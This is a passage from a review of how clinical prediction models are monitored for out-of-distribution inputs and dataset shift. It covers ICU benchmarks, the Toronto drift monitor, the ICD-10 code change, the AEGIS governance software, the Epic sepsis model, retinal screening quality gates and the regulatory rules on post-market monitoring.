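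The near-OOD results are close to chance except for the heart unit, where the flow scored patients from other units as more ordinary than the heart patients it was trained on. HI-VAE, a detector designed for mixed data types, also performed poorly, with AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.69 even in the far-OOD tests. The benchmark excluded every patient with a missing value in the chosen features, so it did not test how the detectors handle missing data, one of the main difficulties of real records.

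Younger and older patients may have records too similar for any detector to separate well. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore also created artificial errors that should be detectable, by multiplying one feature by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a mistake in units might. On eICU, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.81, 0.88 and 0.90, respectively. It may have stayed below 1 because multiplying a value near zero hardly changes it.

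The simpler network's maximum softmax probability became worse at detecting errors as they grew, with its detection score falling from 0.41 to 0.27 and then 0.14. Many networks become more confident further from their training data. Suppose a feature value of 2 produces a logit of 1, or a probability of 73%. If the logit rises in proportion, a value of 20 produces a logit of 10 and a probability of 99.995%, so the faulty record looks like the safest one. A transformer, a type of network that can relate features to one another, reduced this problem but did not remove it.

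The thesis proposes a correction, described in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024). It looks for unusually large values in the last hidden layer of the primary model:

g(x) = ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖

h(x) is the list of values in that layer, and τ is a limit based on ordinary cases. With a limit of 5 and values of 3, 12 and 7, the excesses are 0, 7 and 2, so the measure is √(0² + 7² + 2²) = √53, or about 7.3. A detector can use the measure as a warning of overconfidence alongside its usual score. A few outliers in the data used to set the limit can push it so high that the measure misses OOD cases.

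### Do unusual patients get worse predictions?

Dam and colleagues tested this with 44,837 patients. They trained a separate autoencoder for each hospital and another on pooled data from two hospitals, then compared the primary models' AUROC at different anomaly scores. Every primary model did worse when the anomaly score was above the 99th percentile.

But those patients may be hard for any model to predict. The drop was about as large for the university hospital's own model as for models from elsewhere. At lower scores, the university hospital's model got steadily worse as patients became less like those of the other two hospitals, while the models trained at those hospitals performed at a lower but fairly stable level. If unfamiliarity were the whole cause, the outside models' performance should have dropped most. Much of the pattern came from heart-surgery patients, and without them all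 the models performed similarly.

The same patients show how an input detector can miss a harmful difference. About half the patients at OLVG, one of the teaching hospitals, had had heart surgery, so its model knew such patients well. Maasstad, the other teaching hospital, does no heart surgery. Among heart-surgery patients at the university hospital, 2.2% died or returned to intensive care within a week:

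| Model trained at | Average predicted risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| University hospital | 3.2% | 0.77 |
| OLVG | 8.5% | 0.76 |
| Maasstad | 6.0% | 0.71 |

The OLVG model ranked these patients by risk almost as well as the local model did, but it overestimated their risk nearly fourfold, more than the model trained without heart surgery patients. Dam and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, differences in surgical technique and local discharge rules, which may not show in the patients' recorded data.

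Azizmalayeri also reports worse model performance for OOD patients in fall prevention and in comparisons of intensive-care units, which rate each unit by how its patients fare against a model's predictions. In these comparisons, errors on unusual patients can make a whole unit look better or worse than it is. For example, a unit may treat rare conditions for which the model underestimates risk. If the model expected 50 deaths, a correct model would have expected 65, and 50 patients died, the unit would be rated average even though its results were excellent.

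A detector can also help explain why a model fails at a new hospital. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, use an autoencoder to divide a new hospital's patients into those who resemble the original training data ("familiar") and those who do not ("unfamiliar"). Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients at its original hospital and 16% of 1,000 patients at a new one. If 700 of the new patients are familiar, with an error rate of 10%, and 300 are unfamiliar, with a rate of 30%, then the model is as accurate as before on familiar patients, and the increase in errors comes from the unfamiliar ones. A high error rate among familiar patients would be more worrying, because it would suggest overfitting or a change in how the data relate to the outcome.

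The study applied the method to Dutch patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, using a model that predicts death after the procedure. In several comparisons the overall result was poor, but the model did as well as it had originally for some subgroups. In others the overall result was acceptable, but the model had clinically relevant weaknesses in particular subgroups. Older methods based on a classifier need the original hospital's patient data for every new comparison, whereas this method lets the hospital share the trained autoencoder instead. The hospital should train the autoencoder on patients whose data were not used to train the primary model, to avoid biasing the comparison.

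One drawback of withholding predictions for unusual patients is that they are often the sickest. In MIMIC-IV, *STREAM* found that 33.5% of patients who spent at most a tenth of their time within the usual physiological states died in intensive care, compared with 3.2% of those who spent at least nine tenths of their time within them. A mortality model may correctly assign such patients a high risk, and a detector that withheld that prediction would remove a warning where it could matter most.

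### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies to follow a model over time. It covers 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, the main model used 91 features, such as laboratory tests and blood transfusions, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

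After comparing several detectors on artificial shifts, Subasri and colleagues chose one that applies maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs. It needs no outcomes but can detect only changes that alter the predictions. They then looked for real changes in the archive:

| Change | Did the monitor detect it? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly in younger groups |
| Patients' sex | No |
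| Admissions from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals, 2015 | No |
| Fewer BNP tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Fewer D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 period as a whole | No |
| April 2020 | Yes |

Troponin is a marker of heart damage, BNP of heart failure and D-dimer of blood clots. The new troponin test changed how the laboratory measured troponin, while the other two changes were in how often doctors ordered the tests. There may have been no alarm for the troponin change because the model made little use of troponin or because the new values barely changed its predictions. If the predictions stayed equally accurate, no alarm was the right result. The BNP and D-dimer changes happened around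 2015 and 2018, but the study is inconsistent about which came first.

Predictions got worse for some patients after both changes. AUROC fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for people with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. This is better evidence of harm than most studies of alarms offer. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the missing tests caused the decline, since the share of patients who died also changed around the time of some of the alarms.

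The hospital results can depend on the direction of the move, even though the difference between the two populations is the same both ways. The monitor uses the outputs of a model trained on the first population, so each direction involves a different model. Moving the community model to academic hospitals lowered AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, which would have looked like an improvement on its own, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on how many of the predicted deaths occur, fell by 0.26.

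The monitor detected no shift across the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole, but a 14-day moving window revealed a brief one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A one-month change makes up only a small part of the data in a longer comparison. The first wave also triggered a late alarm in the Ontario X-rays of Kore and colleagues.

### Retraining when an alarm sounds

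Subasri and colleagues also tested retraining the model after an alarm. They replayed patient records from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day and retrained the model on recent patients whenever the monitor detected a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or not retraining at all. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, 1,000 admissions per test and a p-value threshold of 0.01. Training on longer periods made the model overfit and forget what it had learned earlier.

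The reported size of the benefit is hard to believe. During the pandemic, the retrained model's AUROC was reportedly 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's. Even if the retrained model had reached 0.90, the unchanged one would have scored 0.46, worse than chance. Yet its AUROC in the disease groups for which the study gives figures ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, and the largest fall reported for any group after a shift was 0.26. The 0.44 may be a misprint. The team also seems to have chosen its settings on the same 18 months in which it measured the benefit, which would make retraining look better than it would be on new data.

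Although the alarm works without outcome data, the model can't be retrained until outcomes are known. The 60-day period allowed for delays in collecting and reporting deaths, so a hospital might detect a shift in its first week and still lack the data to correct for it. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, list this among the limits of retraining after an alarm. They add that a statistically significant change can trigger an update with no clinical value, and that some updates do not restore acceptable performance.

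Retraining can also undo a model's success. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of results would die without extra care, and an alert leads to care that halves their death rate. A model retrained on those patients will estimate their risk at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts stop and the death rate returns to 40%. Subasri and colleagues mention the risk of such feedback loops, but their replay could not produce one because no doctor acted on the model's predictions.

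### A change of diagnosis codes

Some shifts come from administrative changes. In October 2015, American hospitals replaced the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) with the tenth, and the number of available diagnosis codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied the effect of this change in 239,246 admissions from MIMIC-IV between 2008 and 2019. They grouped the old and new codes into common chapters, trained a separate model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, and tested every model on every year.

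Models generally did well when the training and test years used the same edition, and worse when they did not, because the grouping had not made the editions equivalent. After the change, heart and circulatory codes became less common and imaging codes became more common. The link between some chapters and death also changed, although the overall death rate stayed stable. The covariate shift and the concept drift had the same cause, so a detector that used only the inputs could have warned of both.

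Fernández-Narro and colleagues then asked whether changes in the data match changes in performance. They used one clustering method to divide the 12 years into two groups, once by the data and once by the models' performance. The two divisions nearly coincided, with p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for almost every measure. Those p-values were calculated as if the years were independent, though neighbouring years resemble each other. Two cuts at random points in the series would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. The evidence therefore comes from one large event that affected both the data and the models, and it provides little basis for judging whether a smaller shift in the data would predict a loss of accuracy.

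The dates are also approximate, because MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year range for each admission to protect patients. The assigned year can therefore be off by one year. The analysis puts the break in 2014 or 2015. Repeating the analysis with the original three-year groups led to the same main conclusions.

The change to the new codes was public, so a hospital did not need a detector to learn about it. Davis and colleagues recommend that staff track such planned changes, remap a model's inputs in advance, and reserve data-driven alarms for unannounced changes. An alarm would still be a useful second check when staff overlook a model that depends on a changed code.

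### AEGIS

An alarm is more useful if the hospital or vendor has decided beforehand what to do about it. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, present software that turns monitoring results into such decisions. Each time new data arrive, it retrains the model and answers two separate questions, whether the new version is fit for release and whether the version already in use is still safe. In a test on sepsis prediction, it used these rules:

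| Output | Which model it concerns | Main trigger in the sepsis test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | New version | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | New version | Sensitivity below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | New version | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Approve | New version | All checks passed |
| Alarm | Version in use | Poor results on the new data, or a drift score above 0.90 |

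The drift score comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of 34 features, corrected for the number of tests. The published scores match the share of features that changed significantly (0.412, for example, is 14 out of 34).

Because the two questions are separate, AEGIS can approve a new version while raising an alarm about the old one. This happened when Afdideh and colleagues fed it 100 records with extremely distorted values. The old version failed on them, but the new version still passed its checks on a fixed test set. After 25,000 corrupted records, the new version's sensitivity fell to 0.428. AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm, which left no safe version to use. The team designed these cases to trigger particular outputs, so they confirm that the rules work as written but not that the thresholds are good. A second test, on outlining brain tumours in MRI scans, used real differences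 between groups of patients and a simpler set of rules.

The cross-site test is more informative about detection. Afdideh and colleagues drew 100 batches of patients from the hospital that had supplied the reference data and 100 from another hospital:

| Patients per batch | AUROC of the drift score | Average score, other hospital | Other-hospital batches above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
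| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

With 100 patients, the score ranked every batch from the other hospital above every batch from the same one, but no batch reached the threshold of 0.30. The same-hospital batches averaged about 0.001, so a lower threshold would have separated the two groups. The score also rises with batch size, so the same threshold is much harder to reach with data from a small hospital than from a large one.

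None of the 100 same-hospital batches scored above 0.30, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. The score never reached 0.90, so the change of hospital alone would have led to conditional approval of a new version but no drift alarm about the old one.

Collecting the records of 500 patients can take a long time. The 20-bed intensive-care unit at Maasstad contributed 10,092 patients to the study by Dam and colleagues over almost 15 years, or about 57 a month. At that rate, a batch of 500 would take nearly nine months.

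A different hospital is also a fairly easy shift to detect. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets and found that 18 to 29 of 48 variables differed strongly between any two of them. Such differences can harm a model's performance. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* trained a classifier to distinguish hospitals by their patients' data, and found that covariate shift had a significant effect on transferred models in every task it tested. A new treatment within one hospital might change far fewer variables and harm performance as much.

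Afdideh and colleagues state that the drift score cannot detect concept drift, and leave that to future work. AEGIS partly compensates by also checking the models' performance on newly labelled patients, but it can only do so once the labels are available. The score also tests each feature separately, so it misses changes in how features combine. For example, if high heart rates used to occur with low blood pressure and now occur with high blood pressure, each measurement can keep the same distribution.

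The sepsis model itself is unsuitable for clinical use, as the paper says. Its inputs summarize each patient's whole stay in intensive care, and the length of that stay was among the most influential. A doctor who needs a warning early in the stay does not yet have that information.

### Clinical notes and language models

None of these record studies from 2025 and 2026 monitors a language model or tests a detector on doctors' free-text notes. Afdideh and colleagues suggest that AEGIS could govern language-processing software, but they tested it only on tables and scans. Its drift score would need to be redesigned for notes, because a note has no fixed list of features to compare one by one.

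Scoring notes by their likelihood under a language model would avoid that problem, but repetition could inflate the likelihood, as it does for protein sequences. Clinical staff often copy passages from earlier notes into new ones, so such a detector might rate a note as ordinary even if its only new sentence describes something absent from the model's training data.

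## Field reports, surveys and official guidance

Hospital staff have responded to problems with deployed models by switching the models off, changing their thresholds or sending patients elsewhere. In the published cases below, the problems were noticed by nurses, clinical teams or researchers, never by a learned OOD detector. The accounts contain enough detail to judge whether a detector would have helped.

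### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals have used it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems:

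| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If only patients without alerts had left, the share with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14% by the third week (953 of 6,634). The remaining 410 or so extra alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients.

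It is less clear whether those alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) call them spurious and say the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. One of these authors chairs the Michigan committee that switched the model off. Wong and colleagues instead point to cancelled surgery and sicker patients, which would be a covariate shift. They did not measure the model's accuracy, but they add that even correct alerts might have been of little use, because many hospitals designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

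A batch test would very probably have raised an alarm, as the output monitor that Subasri and colleagues ran on Toronto records did for April 2020. But cancelled surgery changes the mix of patients, so the test would have raised an alarm whether the alerts were right or wrong.

A simple count of alerts might have worked as well. The 24 hospitals had about 420 patients each before the pandemic, and the usual share of patients with alerts was 9%. If patients were independent, one hospital's daily share would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so the second week's 15% was more than four standard deviations above the usual level. If Michigan followed the average pattern, staff there could have seen the rise on a chart of this share about a week before the pause.

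### A fault that was already in the training data

A more basic problem with the same model was that it predicted sepsis poorly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what later happened to patients in 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, about 12% of which involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

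Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis during development. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team left out scores produced after a clinician had acted.

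*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, cites other figures that show the same pattern. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

This fault was in the labels the model learned from, so it affected familiar patients as much as unfamiliar ones, and an input detector could not have found it. The validation used pre-pandemic records, and nothing suggests the patients were unusual. Only a comparison with a better definition of sepsis could reveal the fault.

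Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold varied from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

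The new version also comes with a crude input check. On Epic's recommendation, the evaluation ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available, because these early scores had varied too much in Epic's own tests. This excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The rule removes unreliable scores but leaves some patients who arrive very ill without a usable score.

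### Faults that follow a software update

Input detectors look more promising when the equipment changes. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, describes a breast-screening site that upgraded its mammography system's software. The AI product then began recommending recall for nearly half of the women, three times as many as before. The clinical team noticed, and a new threshold for the upgraded software returned the recall rate to an acceptable level.

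The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, a kind of covariate shift that batch detectors find easily. Here too, counting recalls would probably have been enough. The old recall rate must have been about 16%, or 8 women in every 50. After the upgrade, about 24 of the first 50 would have been recalled, a difference of six standard deviations. An input detector would have one advantage: it could point to the images as the cause.

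In another of the College's cases, a hospital updated an AI program that measures lung nodules, then ran the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. An input detector would not have flagged the update, because the scans had not changed.

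Some cases need no learned detector. The College gives a hypothetical example in which an emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The product is not designed for children and does not prioritize the scan of a child with bleeding in the skull. The radiographer sees the abnormality but says nothing, assuming that the software will flag it, and the report is delayed by several hours. The child's age is in the record, so a one-line rule could have caught the case. In the example, the department responds by moving every child's head scan to the top of the list.

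### Image-quality gates in eye screening

The input check with the most published field experience is the image-quality gate in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The software first checks whether a photograph of the retina is good enough to read. If not, it gives no diagnosis, and staff retake the photograph or refer the patient to an eye specialist.

A gate is narrower than an OOD detector because it checks for one known kind of fault. It will pass a sharp photograph of a disease that the software was never trained to recognise. Such diseases are common enough for this to matter. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, followed 183 Danish patients who had AI screening at their general practice and then an examination by eye specialists. The specialists recorded findings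 unrelated to diabetic retinopathy in 96 of them, including signs of glaucoma and cataract. Some of these findings came from tests of vision or eye pressure, so they may not have been visible in the photographs.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known field study of a gate. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's screening software in eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses had previously waited one to two weeks, typically, for an ophthalmologist to read their photographs, so an instant result was an improvement. But they photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *MIT Technology Review* reported at the time that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which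 was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph, and sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it.

Similar rejection rates occurred in later deployments outside Thailand, but products differed greatly. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample from about 600,000 patients screened with Google's software. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, ran two commercial products, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on the same photographs from a German diabetes centre. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* covers a community health centre in Moga, India.

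| Deployment | Rejected or flagged by the software | Ungradable according to human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu, India, 2019–2023 | 20.9% of images | 13.1% |
| Germany, 2020–2023, IDx-DR | 25.5% of patients | See below |
| Germany, 2020–2023, RetCAD | 7.0% of patients | See below |
| Moga, India | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% |
| Denmark, 2022–2023, RetinaLyze | 0% of images | 18.6% |

In Germany, an ophthalmologist using only the photographs could grade 1,217 of the 1,716 patients, and IDx-DR could grade 1,145, so IDx-DR was only slightly stricter than a human reader. Good photographs were harder to get because the clinic did not dilate patients' pupils.

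### What a strict gate costs

In the Tamil Nadu sample, the software rejected 947 photographs as ungradable and graded 674 as showing moderate or worse retinopathy. Patients with ungradable photographs were also referred, so more patients were sent to specialists for ungradable photographs than for those disease grades. Human graders would have rejected 351 fewer photographs. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouded lenses and pupils that do not open fully may explain the difference.

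The developers deliberately made the gate strict to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis that follows, and the software detected 97.0% of severe cases among the accepted photographs. Staff could also take up to three photographs of each eye and dilate the pupils if all of them failed.

Accuracy figures that leave out the patients a gate rejects can overstate how well a product works for the whole clinic. IDx-DR detected 90% of cases of more than mild retinopathy among the patients it could grade, but only 53% when patients without a result were included. From the published figures, 130 of the 571 patients without a result (23%) had more than mild disease, compared with 16% of those it graded. Rejected patients were therefore more likely to need a specialist, so a missing result should not be taken as reassuring.

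Referral solves this only if patients attend. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,121 eye examinations at primary care clinics in Pennsylvania that led to a recommendation to see an eye specialist, because of either a finding or unusable images. Only 32.3% led to a recorded visit within 180 days. Doctors had read these images without AI, and the study may have missed some visits outside the hospital system. In the German study, all 130 patients who had more than mild disease but no result were examined. If they had attended at the Pennsylvania rate, 88 of them would have gone unexamined.

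Contacting patients quickly may reduce missed follow-ups. In Pennsylvania, patients' odds of missing the follow-up were 63% lower when staff contacted them on the day of the examination or the next day, after adjustment for other factors. This is a correlation, and patients who are easy to reach may also be more likely to attend.

### What a loose gate costs

The Danish product has a separate output for poor images but never gave that output in the study. Two human checkers judged 68 images ungradable. The software missed 5 of 19 cases of retinopathy with all images included, and 3 of 15 without the ungradable ones. Sensitivity rose from 74% to 80%, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

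In Moga, the software identified only 8% of the eyes that human graders considered ungradable. Of the 50 ungradable eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the software accepted all 21. A working check would have usefully sent those patients to a specialist, even though the stated reason would have been wrong.

RetCAD flags poor-quality images and recommends referral, but still gives them a severity score rather than rejecting them. Poschkamp and colleagues found that the score was less accurate on poorer images. They could also adjust the referral threshold to suit their own patients. Among gradable patients, RetCAD detected 70% of those with more than mild disease at the maker's threshold and 94% at a much lower one, but its specificity fell from 94% to 69%. They chose the lower threshold using the same patients, so it may perform less well on others.

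### How often anyone checks

Field reports cover hospitals that looked for a problem, so they contain little information about hospitals that did not. Use of the Epic model after researchers published its poor results in June 2021 gives some indication. According to Epic's figures, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had moved to the new one. Some of those still using the original may have checked it and found it good enough, since its AUROC reached 0.84 in one of the four health systems tested.

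Manufacturers publish few checks of their own. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, believe that theirs is the first large report on how an approved AI product for eye disease performed after its launch, although American regulators cleared the first such product in 2018. The Indian study shows why such reports are rare. The team drew about 400 images each quarter, and three ophthalmologists graded each one, but the published sample contains only 146 severe cases from four and a half years, or about eight per quarter. One extra missed case would lower a quarter's measured sensitivity by 12 percentage points, so the audit can establish long-term accuracy but would be slow to detect a sudden decline.

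*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the model after launch. This evidence doesn't fully support the title, because papers about building a model often end at launch, and a hospital may have a process that no paper mentions. The finding fits the Michigan case in one respect, because the warning there began with complaints from nurses rather than a scheduled check.

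### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main binding rules concern monitoring and incident reporting in general. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices (Post-Market Surveillance Requirements) Regulations 2024 require manufacturers to monitor each device throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. Separate radiation rules place a more limited duty on hospitals, which must keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionizing radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must give each product's name, maker, version and installation date. The rule does not cover software that interprets photographs of the retina or skin, but the Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to list all their AI devices.

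The European Union's Medical Device Regulation likewise makes manufacturers responsible for surveillance after a product reaches the market. The EU's AI Act also requires organizations that use high-risk AI to monitor it according to the maker's instructions. But for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, this duty will apply in August 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These reports begin after someone suspects harm, whereas an input detector is supposed to warn beforehand.

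None of these rules specifically requires an OOD detector. A manufacturer could meet a general duty to monitor with regular audits, user complaints or a count of failed scans. But *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026, and warns that this will help patients only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring.

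Professional advice is more detailed but not binding. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that departments:

- compare the AI's answers with pathology results, patient outcomes or radiologists' reports
- track how often radiologists disagree with the AI
- check performance separately for different scanners and image-processing software
- watch for changes in patients, referrals and disease prevalence
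- report incidents to the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, without relying on the vendor to do so

The fourth item comes closest to OOD detection, but the College does not recommend a method. It also suggests asking suppliers how they monitor for "performance degradation or data drift". A supplier could answer that question without having a detector that checks individual cases.

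The College's example of an alarm is a rise in disagreement about collapsed lungs from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could lead to a review of the affected cases. With 100 cases in each audit, the change from 3 to 8 disagreements could easily be chance, but with 300 in each, a change from 9 to 24 would be hard to explain that way. The simplest audit the College describes reviews only the X-rays that the AI marked as positive, so it can reveal false positives but not missed cases, which were the main fault of the brain-bleed product that Fang and colleagues monitored.

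### Who should pay and who should act

The College divides the work along legal lines, with manufacturers responsible for product surveillance and hospitals for monitoring local use. This division is awkward for an input detector because the manufacturer has the training data that define what is familiar, while the hospital has the new cases and the outcomes that show whether an alarm mattered. A third company may run the platform that connects them, and the College advises hospitals to decide in advance who produces the monitoring data.

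A manufacturer that sets a strict gate gets better accuracy on the accepted images, but clinics and patients have to deal with the extra referrals. Brant and colleagues say that each institution could in principle have its own setting. That would let a clinic with few specialists choose a looser gate, but it would also make the clinic partly responsible for the resulting errors. A contract could instead require the manufacturer to report accuracy for all patients, including those without a result, which would remove much of the incentive to reject difficult images.

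Hospitals are in the best position to investigate an alarm, because the cause is often local. Finlayson and colleagues recommend an easy way for clinicians to report odd predictions and a governance committee that tracks planned changes in equipment and software. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes dedicated hospital units for this work, modelled on existing quality-improvement teams. Both proposals need staff time, and much of it would go to false alarms, because most flags for rare faults fall on ordinary cases. The College acknowledges that monitoring needs funding and that not all British hospitals have the software to automate it. It recommends frequent checks for high-risk uses and lighter ones elsewhere, so that monitoring does not use up the time that AI saves.

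An accreditor or regulator is too far away to investigate a sudden change at one hospital, but it could require each hospital to name someone to receive alarms, with the authority to suspend a model. The College already advises departments to make one person responsible for monitoring and to agree on escalation thresholds, but it cannot compel them to do so. Software such as AEGIS can apply thresholds automatically, though someone still has to choose them and deal with the result.

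Suspending a model can also harm patients. In the Michigan validation, the sepsis model performed poorly overall but still identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 17 a month. A hospital that switches off such an alert needs another way to find those patients.
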